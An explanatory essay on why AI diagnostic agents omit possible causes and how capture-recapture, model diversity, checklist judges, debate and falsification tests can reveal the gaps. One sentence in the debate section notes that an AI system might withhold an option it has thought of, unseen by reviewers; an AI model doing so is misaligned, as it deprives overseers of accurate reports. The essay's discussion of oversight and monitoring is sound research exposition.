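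She can do this only for past incidents whose cause she knows. The blocking experiment had a similar advantage because it used a marked point that no doctor would have in practice. Simply telling a model to be more patient can cause the opposite problem. Claude Opus 4.8 answered prematurely in only 11 percent of cases but never gave an answer in 60 percent, and its accuracy was 34 percent. Feng and colleagues raised its accuracy to 85 percent by giving it notes on how to distinguish similar diseases and using a separate check to determine whether the evidence was sufficient.

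Agents can also reach the right diagnosis without investigating fully. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 754 faults in two online systems and let agents investigate them with standard tools. The agents received lists of all the possible components and fault types, so the right labels were always available. In 33 percent of cases on one system and 29 percent on the other, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without collecting all the evidence needed to support it. An agent with this habit could do well on familiar faults and still miss an expired certificate, because it would accept its first plausible diagnosis without running the test that could rule it out.

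## Measuring what a list omits

An engineer who doesn't know the right answer can still estimate how many causes a list omits by comparing it with a second list. Suppose she asks two agents separately for every plausible cause of the web service's failure, then strikes out the ones that make no sense. The first list has 10 causes left, the second has 8, and 5 are on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all the plausible causes, the first list contains about five eighths of them, so the total is about 10 × 8/5 = 16. The two lists together name 13 causes, so about 3 are missing from both.

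### From counting animals to counting faults

Biologists devised this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch n₁ animals, mark them and let them go. Later they catch n₂ animals and find that m of them carry a mark. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population, the size of the population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

Software engineers borrowed the method for inspections, in which several people separately read a document or program and look for faults. Each inspector is like a day of trapping, and a fault that two inspectors report is like a recaptured animal. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, credit the first use in inspections to Eick and colleagues in the early 1990s. Eick's team didn't know the true number of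 faults, so they showed the estimates to the inspectors, who found them plausible. That is weak support, because inspectors who had all missed the same fault would have had no reason to object.

Briand and colleagues ran a stricter test on eight requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. Each contained 15 to 29 known faults and had been inspected by six to eight software professionals at NASA. The researchers formed smaller teams from these inspectors and compared the estimates with the known number of faults. The estimates were generally too low, and no version of the method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The version they recommend, the jackknife estimator, allows for some faults being harder to find than others. With three inspectors, its estimates were typically 27 percent too low.

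*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates how many faults remain, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) concluded that most evaluations favored the jackknife version but that engineers still had little experience using it in practice.

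### Why independence decides the matter

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a cause any more or less likely to be on the other. The table shows what happens when this assumption is false. In each row, the true number of plausible causes is 16, and one agent lists 10 of them while the other lists 8.

| How the agents work | Causes on both lists | Different causes named | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
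|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5 | 13 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| With shared habits | 7 | 11 | 11.4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| As specialists in different areas | 2 | 16 | 40 | 24 | 0 |

When shared habits raise the overlap to 7, the lists omit more causes than before, but almost nothing seems to be missing. Specialists' lists barely overlap, so many causes seem to be missing even when the lists together cover them all.

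Two agents' lists can overlap too much even without shared training, if some causes are easier to think of. Suppose there are 20 causes. Each agent has a 90 percent chance of listing each of 10 obvious ones and a 10 percent chance of listing each of 10 obscure ones. On average, each agent lists 10 causes and the two lists share 8.2, so the estimated total is about 12. Together the lists contain nearly 12 causes, so they seem complete, but about 8 are missing.

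Even slight dependence between samples can make the estimate badly wrong. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulates three samples. An item in the first sample has a 60 percent chance of being in the second, compared with 50 percent for any other item. A method that assumes these two samples are independent puts the share of the population missing from all three at 4.6 percent, when the true share is 12.5 percent. The simulation used a million draws, so more data wouldn't have helped.

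The estimate can still serve as a limit. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, study AI agents that pass promising items to a human assessor. They assume that, among the valid items, one agent's choosing an item never makes another agent less likely to choose it. For two agents, the number of missing items is then at least

(found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both.

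For the original lists of causes, this gives 5 × 3/5 = 3.

In their example, three AI reviewers together select 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. Each reviewer found 30 accepted papers that neither of the others found, each pair found 6 that the third missed, and all three found 12. Among the papers the third reviewer didn't select, the other two each found 30 alone and both found 6, so all three missed at least 30 × 30/6 = 150 acceptable papers. Their combined recall is therefore at most 120/270, or 44 percent. It could be as low as 13 percent, because the data don't rule out that all 800 unselected papers were acceptable.

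If two agents don't specialise, a small overlap between their lists is good evidence that the lists are incomplete. A large overlap is not evidence that nothing is missing, because there may be causes that neither agent would ever name. If an expired certificate were a seventeenth cause of this kind, the engineer's counts would not change and the estimate would still be 16.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

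Using models from different companies may not produce independent lists, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the first set and 60 percent in the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random.

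Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so the two best models available may be a poor choice when independent answers are needed. Comparing the models with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone and part of the agreement may come from the questions.

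This measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. Suppose at least one model is wrong on 100 questions, and both are wrong on 10 of these, always with the same answer. Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100 percent and this one 10 percent. The lower figure is more useful to the engineer, because on the other 90 questions one model has the right answer that the other lacks. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two models' consistent errors, which also suggests that a second model can be worth consulting.

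How the engineer combines the models' answers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong choice 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Pooling the answers therefore kept many correct ones that voting discarded. With only a few choices per question, though, at least one of 15 models will sometimes pick the right one by luck, which is much less likely when models write their own answers.

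*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy to pass. Two answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither paper collected human answers for comparison.

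Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the responses compared it to a river. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. Five models produced most of those responses, so other differences between the models may have contributed, but the result is a reason to ask each model for a list rather than its best answer.

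### Whether people and other methods add more

Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's responses do. A person's list might therefore add more than another model's, although varied answers are not necessarily good ones. None of these studies compared the two on the same diagnostic problem.

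A small amount of direct evidence comes from a system for diagnosing faults in driverless mining trucks, which Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues built with Volvo Autonomous Solutions and tested on 12 past incidents (*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, 2026). Four analysts, all running on Claude Sonnet 5, investigate in separate sessions with different methods. One builds a fault tree, another asks a chain of "why" questions, a third traces the code, and the fourth looks for recent changes that could have caused the fault. If the person who reported the incident suspected a cause, a fifth analyst evaluates that theory, which the other four never see.

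The system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The system cost about nine times as much per incident as the single agent, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. Human experts accepted at least one hypothesis in nine cases. In eight of these, more than one analyst had contributed to the accepted hypothesis. In the ninth, only the analyst with the reporter's theory produced it, and both experts gave it the highest mark.

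In that case, one person's suspicion added an option that four analysts running on the same model had missed. But a person's theory can also narrow a search. In another case, the single agent saw the reporter's mistaken theory, and all three of its hypotheses followed it. Giving the theory to only one analyst is an easy way to keep the option without influencing the rest.

New data may matter as much as new analysts. Every analyst starts from the same summary of unusual events, which a shared step extracts from the truck's recording. Seegers and colleagues point out that this summary can miss a cause that leaves no anomaly, such as a message that was never sent. The analysts can query the logs themselves, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to look for such a cause.

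### Counting agreement as corroboration

The truck system ranks a hypothesis higher when several analysts reach it, which makes sense if the analysts are independent. Suppose an analyst is four times as likely to name a cause when it is real as when it isn't. If three independent analysts all name it, their agreement multiplies its odds by 4³, or 64. If the three always give the same answer, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4, however different their reports look.

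In one incident, a truck tipped out its load after a safety stop and a restart, although its trailer was still tilted. Three analysts separately found that the restart had created a new safety check, which briefly and wrongly reported a safe angle. Their hypothesis ranked first and included the name of the faulty function.

The rule did worse when a truck drove onto a ramp edge it should have treated as a forbidden drop. Only the analyst that built fault trees found that briefly going too fast had switched off the truck's search for dangerous terrain. Both experts accepted this hypothesis, but the system ranked it third.

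The ranking as a whole had mixed results. One expert accepted a hypothesis in nine cases, and the first one accepted was ranked at the top in seven of them, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order. For the stricter expert, who accepted hypotheses in four cases, the ranking was no better than random. Eight of the nine accepted hypotheses had several contributors, but this doesn't show much, because the experts saw only the top three hypotheses in each case and the ranking rule already favored those with several contributors.

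A model's agreement with itself can be even less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports on 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. On 77 percent of the difficult science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48 percent of those questions. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so the exact rate may not hold for current ones.

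Chang and Zhang prove more generally that if several agents judge an item only through the same internal representation of it, no statistic calculated from their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. Adding agents also can't reduce the error below a fixed floor unless the representation contains everything needed to decide. If every agent treats failed handshakes as a sign of a network fault and none considers certificates, a hundred agents would blame the network just as firmly when the certificate had expired as when the network was down. With an expired certificate, a system that counts agreement would rank the wrong cause higher with each agent it added.

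### Stopping when nothing new appears

Another approach is to keep generating hypotheses until new kinds stop appearing. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, use a version of this rule in a system that looks for scientific laws by running simulated experiments:

1. A small language model proposes five hypotheses, and the system discards any that can't run on the data.
2. The system groups formulas that have the same structure and differ only in their constants.
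3. It calculates the entropy of the groups, as semantic entropy does for answers.
4. It draws another five and recalculates. It stops when the entropy changes by less than 0.1 between batches, or when it has 20 hypotheses.

A larger model then uses the groups to suggest experiments on which the hypotheses disagree.

The rule tracks how the hypotheses are distributed, so it can miss the arrival of a new kind. Suppose the first five hypotheses fall into three groups of 3, 1 and 1. In the next batch, four join the largest group and one starts a new group, making 7, 1, 1 and 1. The entropy only changes from 1.37 to 1.36 bits, so sampling stops even though a new kind of hypothesis has just appeared. Sampling is also capped at 20 draws, which will usually miss a rare hypothesis.

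If all the generators share a blind spot, the rule stops as early as it can. For example, if ten hypotheses all name the network as the cause, their entropy is zero after both the first and second batches. The rule would stop later if the model were unsure about several wrong causes, so an early stop may result from either an easy problem or the model's strong tendency to propose the same cause.

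This risk is real for scientific laws. One of the system's tests, NewtonBench, uses altered physical laws, and without diverse hypotheses the language model drifted toward the textbook versions. On enzyme reactions, a language model working alone also tended to propose textbook formulas and recovered none of the true laws.

The full system recovered the right form of the law in 67.6 percent of NewtonBench tasks and 35.1 percent of enzyme tasks. It can recover from an incomplete set of hypotheses because it generates new ones as experimental results come in and uses a program that searches for formulas without a language model. An engineer who applied only the stopping rule to a fixed set of logs would have neither safeguard.

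Capture-recapture can also help decide when to stop. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses it to predict the total number of bugs in a program while members of the public are still reporting them, treating each batch of reports as a new capture. Chang and Zhang instead show that if the agents are interchangeable, one more agent adds, on average, at most the number of valid items that only one agent has found, divided by the number of agents. This bound is close to the Good-Turing estimate. In the example of the papers, 90 acceptable papers were each found by only one of the three reviewers, so a fourth would add at most 90/3 = 30 on average, although at least 150 are missing.

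When every agent has the same blind spot, they may all list the same causes. No cause then appears on only one agent's list, so the limit is zero. That is correct, because another agent of the same kind would add nothing. But it doesn't mean the list is complete, because the limit doesn't apply to a different kind of agent or to a person.

### Planting answers and measuring the share found

To test for a shared blind spot, the engineer needs a problem whose answer she already knows. In 1972, Mills proposed hiding artificial faults in a program before testers examined it. If S is the number of planted faults, s the number of those that the testers find, and n the number of natural faults they find, then

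recall ≈ s/S and total natural faults ≈ n × S/s.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator again, with the planted faults in place of the marked animals.

Suppose the engineer plants 20 faults in a copy of the web service and the agent finds 15, a recall of 75 percent. If it also finds 12 faults she didn't plant, there should be about 16 natural faults in total, of which it has missed about 4. With so few planted faults, chance alone makes the recall estimate imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 51 to 91 percent.

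The formula assumes that planted and natural faults are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues report Musa and colleagues' objection that planted faults are much easier to find. If the agent finds 75 percent of planted faults but only 40 percent of natural ones, the 12 natural faults it found imply a total of 30, so it has missed 18 rather than the 4 that the formula estimates.

Reusing real mistakes makes the assumption more plausible. Developers had originally made the faults in Briand and colleagues' documents, and researchers put them back for the test. The engineer could similarly recreate past incidents, but somebody eventually explained all of those, so they may still be easier than the ones nobody has explained. For a similar reason, Walia and Carver (2008) tested estimators on requirements documents with natural faults before recommending them for real projects, in *Evaluation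 of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*.

Planted answers also measure recall only for the kinds of answer someone chose to plant. A literature survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), checked its search against two lists of known papers. It describes the result as relative recall because the lists may omit relevant work. The same caution applies to OpenHypBench, whose planted mechanisms came from a language model's suggestions.

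In the web service example, if 5 of the 20 planted faults were expired certificates and the agent missed only those, its recall would be 75 percent overall, but zero for certificates and 100 percent for other faults. The engineer should therefore report recall separately for each kind of fault. If she had never thought of certificates, she might have planted 20 faults of other kinds and measured a recall of 100 percent. Planting faults from other companies' incidents, or asking a colleague to choose the faults, would make the test less likely to omit the same kinds of fault that the agent does.

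Random checks outside the list can be used to estimate how much it omits without choosing any assumptions about the reviewers. For the 1,000 papers, Chang and Zhang calculate that experts could read a random 192 of the 800 that no reviewer selected and estimate the number of missing papers to within 50, with 95 percent confidence. Adding reviewers doesn't increase the number of papers the experts need to read.

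An engineer can't randomly sample causes that nobody has listed, but she can start with an inventory of the company's equipment and files, randomly sample the items that no agent mentioned, and test whether each one works. This would reveal the expired certificate if the inventory included certificates and the sample contained this one.

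## Whether critics and human reviewers notice omitted options

The engineer could ask a second model or a colleague to review the agent's list instead of testing random items from an inventory. The reviewer can check memory, the network and the release against the logs, but has to think of the certificate without seeing it on the list.

### Judging an option and thinking of one

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, show that better judgement alone doesn't reveal omitted options. Suppose a reviewer has a list of three plausible causes for some logs, and can correctly judge whether any cause she asks about could explain them. Her answers about the three listed causes are the same whether or not an expired certificate is also plausible, so she can't tell that it's missing from the list unless she asks about it. She needs only one question to expose a wrong entry.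 If she knew that there were four plausible causes, she would know that the list was incomplete, but she would still have to find the fourth.

The same paper measures the gap with lists of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Models either judged one word at a time or listed every word that fitted. The score, F1, combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing, although it was given all 15 words both times. With reasoning on, it scored 0.98 for both, probably because it could work through the words one by one. Three small models also scored about 0.98 or higher when they wrote the rule as a short program for a computer to run. Both remedies need a rule and a set of candidates, and nobody has a rule that generates every plausible cause of a server failure.

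An incomplete list is especially harmful when it serves as an answer key. In one training experiment, a model learned from rewards based on a key that another model had written. That key contained 93 percent of the right answers, but the trained model was still 1.9 percentage points less accurate than one trained with a complete key.

### Finding what somebody removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests models on an easier task. A model sees a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and it must list the deleted lines. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71 out of 100, with 87 on poems, 95 on number sequences and 31 on code changes. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

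Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate each token to the others. The model can attend to the tokens in an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens to attend to. When they put a visible marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67 to 83 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40 to 62. This fits their explanation, but a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. Someone reviewing a diagnosis can't add a marker without already knowing where the gap is.

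A model can also correctly judge that something is missing without identifying it. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) removes a necessary fact from a long logic problem and tests whether models can tell if a conclusion still follows. GPT-5.5 correctly answered that it didn't in 84 cases, but its reasoning named the missing fact in only 34 of them. In another 21, it attributed the failure to facts that could have been proved. OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model may have identified the right fact more often than the summaries show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is visible, named the missing fact in only 11 percent of its 91 such correct answers.

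### Critics that can add as well as remove

A critic of the agent's list has no complete list to compare it with. Chen and colleagues tested this situation by taking lists of words that share a meaning, either adding two wrong words or removing two right ones, and asking models to correct the lists. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71 and 86 percent of the wrong words but restored only 10 and 15 percent of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 38 percent but also proposed more than five unsupported words for each list that was already complete.

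They then gave GPT-5.1 this task and the one with 15 visible words and a rule. The third column shows how often the model made the same kind of change to a list with no planted error.

| What the researchers did to the list | Planted error corrected | Same kind of change to an intact list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible words: added a wrong word | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
| Visible words: removed a right word | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
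| Shared meaning: added a wrong word | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Shared meaning: removed a right word | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

GPT-5.1 added something to 84 percent of the intact lists, so an addition from it is not a useful warning that a list is incomplete. The engineer could still use its additions as candidates to check. The last row doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 did worse than guessing, because it got credit for a restored word only if it named the particular word the researchers had removed, while any addition to an intact list counted against it. Some of those additions may also have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks.

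A critic that can only remove entries makes the problem harder to see. If the agent lists six causes and two are absurd, a round of criticism leaves four sensible ones. The list looks better, but it still omits the certificate, and further rounds won't add it.

### Turning "is anything missing?" into a checklist

Doctors increasingly use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a second model can spot a fact that the note leaves out. They compared 293 notes that lacked one fact, and 202 with something added or altered, against correct versions of the same notes. Eight versions of a model judge scored the flawed note below the correct one 79 to 94 percent of the time when something had been added or altered. For omissions, they did so 50 to 63 percent of the time, and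 guessing would give 50 percent.

Telling the judge to check for completeness as well mostly made it more suspicious of everything. When it gave a yes-or-no verdict under that instruction, it flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions and 32 percent of the complete ones. A different procedure worked better:

1. A model reads only the transcript of the consultation and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per note.
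2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge checks whether each fact is present in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This system caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A reasoning model told in a single prompt to do the same listing and checking caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. If one note in ten had an omission, about half of the first system's flags and 40 percent of the second's would be correct. Both systems miss most omissions, and they almost always fail when the note repeats the missing fact under another heading, where a reader can still find it.

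Having the list explains only part of the gain. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but asked for one overall score, it ranked 63 percent of the omission pairs correctly, up from 57. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised this to 79 percent. A single omission barely changes an overall score, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three points.

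Fox and colleagues run a model judge of this general kind commercially, and the physician who checked a sample of the results was a co-author. But their main comparison doesn't depend on that physician's opinion, because they themselves had removed the facts.

The method works because the transcript contains information missing from the note. To copy it, the engineer needs a list of possible causes that doesn't come from the agent, such as a catalogue of past failures. She could then ask about each cause in the catalogue, such as "has a certificate expired?", but she would still miss any cause the catalogue omits.

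She must also know what a negative result means. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether models can tell when missing support justifies answering "no". It draws on a distinction from database research between a closed-world assumption, under which anything not recorded is false, and an open-world assumption, under which it is unknown. For example, a monitor reporting no problem is evidence against an expired certificate if it checks every certificate, but not if it checks none.

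### What human reviewers notice

People may not share the models' weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Messages differ from clinical notes, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The physicians still missed at least two thirds of the omissions, and reviewers who miss that many aren't a dependable safeguard.

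Experts raise omissions without prompting. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who reviewed AI answers about research papers complained that the answers left out sections and even whole papers, both before and after the researchers primed them to look for particular errors.

Reviewers who notice the same omission may disagree about its importance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay that reached the right answer without citing the relevant section of the law. All three model judges named the section. Of the three human examiners, one treated the missing citation as decisive and gave the essay a 1, while the others gave it 7 and 8.

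### Debate as a source of options

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other before a judge. This gives a critic a reason to look for omitted options. If one model blames the network, its opponent can win by naming the expired certificate and pointing to the failed handshakes. This works only if the opponent can generate the better option and the judge recognises that it is better.

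Suppose the agent is right in 54 of 100 incidents and leaves the true cause off its list in 40, as in the example at the start. If an opponent names the missing cause in 30 percent of those 40 and the judge accepts it 80 percent of the time, debate corrects about 10 diagnoses. But the opponent also has to argue against the 54 correct ones. If it persuades the judge to reject a tenth of those, about 5 diagnoses become wrong, and accuracy rises only from 54 to 58 percent.

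Experiments support the judge's part more than the opponent's. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 percent and of model judges from 48 to 76 percent. Each question came with two answers, one of them correct, and each debater defended one, so the correct option was never missing. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. On tasks without that advantage, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

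In the word-list reviews, models removed far more wrong words than they restored missing ones, which suggests that they are worse at generating options than at judging them. An opponent built on the same model may miss the same options, but it should do better if it has different data or a catalogue of known faults. The judge's task is easiest when a claim takes little effort to verify, as with an expiry date. An AI system might also withhold an option it has thought of, and a reviewer who sees only its list can't distinguish that from an oversight.

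### Procedures for people

Intelligence agencies have long taught analysts to look for explanations they might have missed. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, an analyst lists the possible explanations, compares each with every piece of evidence, and tries to rule explanations out. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts trained in the method with others from the same cohort who were not. The trained group was slightly less accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 percent. Because the experiment supplied the hypotheses, it tested how people weigh a list and provides little evidence about whether the method helps them extend one.

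In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. Gary Klein, who popularised the technique, has written that imagining an event as past improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for it by 30 percent. But the experiments he cites, reported in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), show only that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain. The events were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the reasons were correct. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) found that a premortem lowered confidence in a plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is appropriate if the plan has hidden flaws, but it doesn't show that anyone found those flaws.

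Appointing a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group regardless of their own view, seems to work less well than real disagreement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a person who sincerely held a minority view prompted more and better solutions than one who was playing the part. The engineer may therefore do better to ask a colleague who already doubts the diagnosis.

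### Seeing the model's answer first

A suggestion from an AI system can change both what people choose and what they think of. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The radiologists could choose any category in every case, so the wrong suggestions affected which one they chose.

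*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a study more directly relevant to the missing-option problem, in which 60 people sketched design ideas after seeing an example. Those who used an AI image generator produced fewer and less varied ideas than those who worked without help, and stayed closer to the example. The fault-tree experiments showed that people who read a list of possible faults also tend to overlook the causes it leaves out, so an AI-written list of causes could plausibly have a similar effect.

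An obvious precaution is to write down one's own answer before seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded their own reading of an X-ray first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. Being less likely to accept correct advice matters less for a list than for a single answer, because the engineer can write her own causes first and then add the agent's, without having to choose between the two lists before testing anything.

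### Signs of early settling inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs that it has settled on an answer too early. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. At the fourth step, they recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers that represents the model's processing) and measured how similar it was across the ten runs.

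When similarity was higher, the agent's behaviour was more stable, with less variation between runs in the number of steps (correlation −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern. But similarity did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. It averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer. The two groups overlapped, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.278).

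Much of the correlation probably came from the evidence the agent had read. Runs that retrieve similar text tend to have similar hidden states and to behave alike. Similarity of the retrieved text predicted stability better than the hidden states did, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. The correlation also disappeared on the harder questions.

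A monitor that used three partial runs could still predict which questions would produce variable behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.81. An engineer might use it to decide where to run the agent again, but it wouldn't warn her about the certificate if every run settled on the network. Prompting an agent to commit to a strategy didn't significantly change its accuracy, though it made its behaviour 28 percent less variable than a neutral prompt of the same length did.

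### Trying to prove the answer wrong

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose a falsification-first standard for AI-assisted science. Researchers would have to publish their best attempts to refute a claim along with the evidence for it, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the claim themselves. Fa and Culjak argue that agents have made supporting analyses so easy to produce that a convincing one is weak evidence, but have made attempts at refutation just as easy.

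To illustrate the danger, they gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first estimated that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre went with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire. The second estimated a score 0.005 points higher (95% confidence interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher). That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the results conflict less than the conclusions do. But someone who read only one report wouldn't know the other analysis was possible.

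Part of the proposal addresses missing options directly by requiring the critic to suggest alternative explanations. The rest tests an existing claim. POPPER, a system published by Kexin Huang and colleagues in 2025, designs a series of such tests and combines the results as e-values. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. In that case, the product of the scores from successive tests has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Three tests that each score 3 give 27, which is enough to accept the claim at that level.

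Checking several predictions protects against a lucky match, but not against an unlisted cause that would produce the same results. If an agent suspects a network fault and looks for failed requests, broken connections and customer complaints, an expired certificate could produce all three. The agent needs a test that would give a different result for a network fault than for other causes.

Fa and Culjak also point out that POPPER only reanalyses existing data, and they want agents to design new experiments as well. The engineer, for example, could replace the network card and see whether the service recovers.
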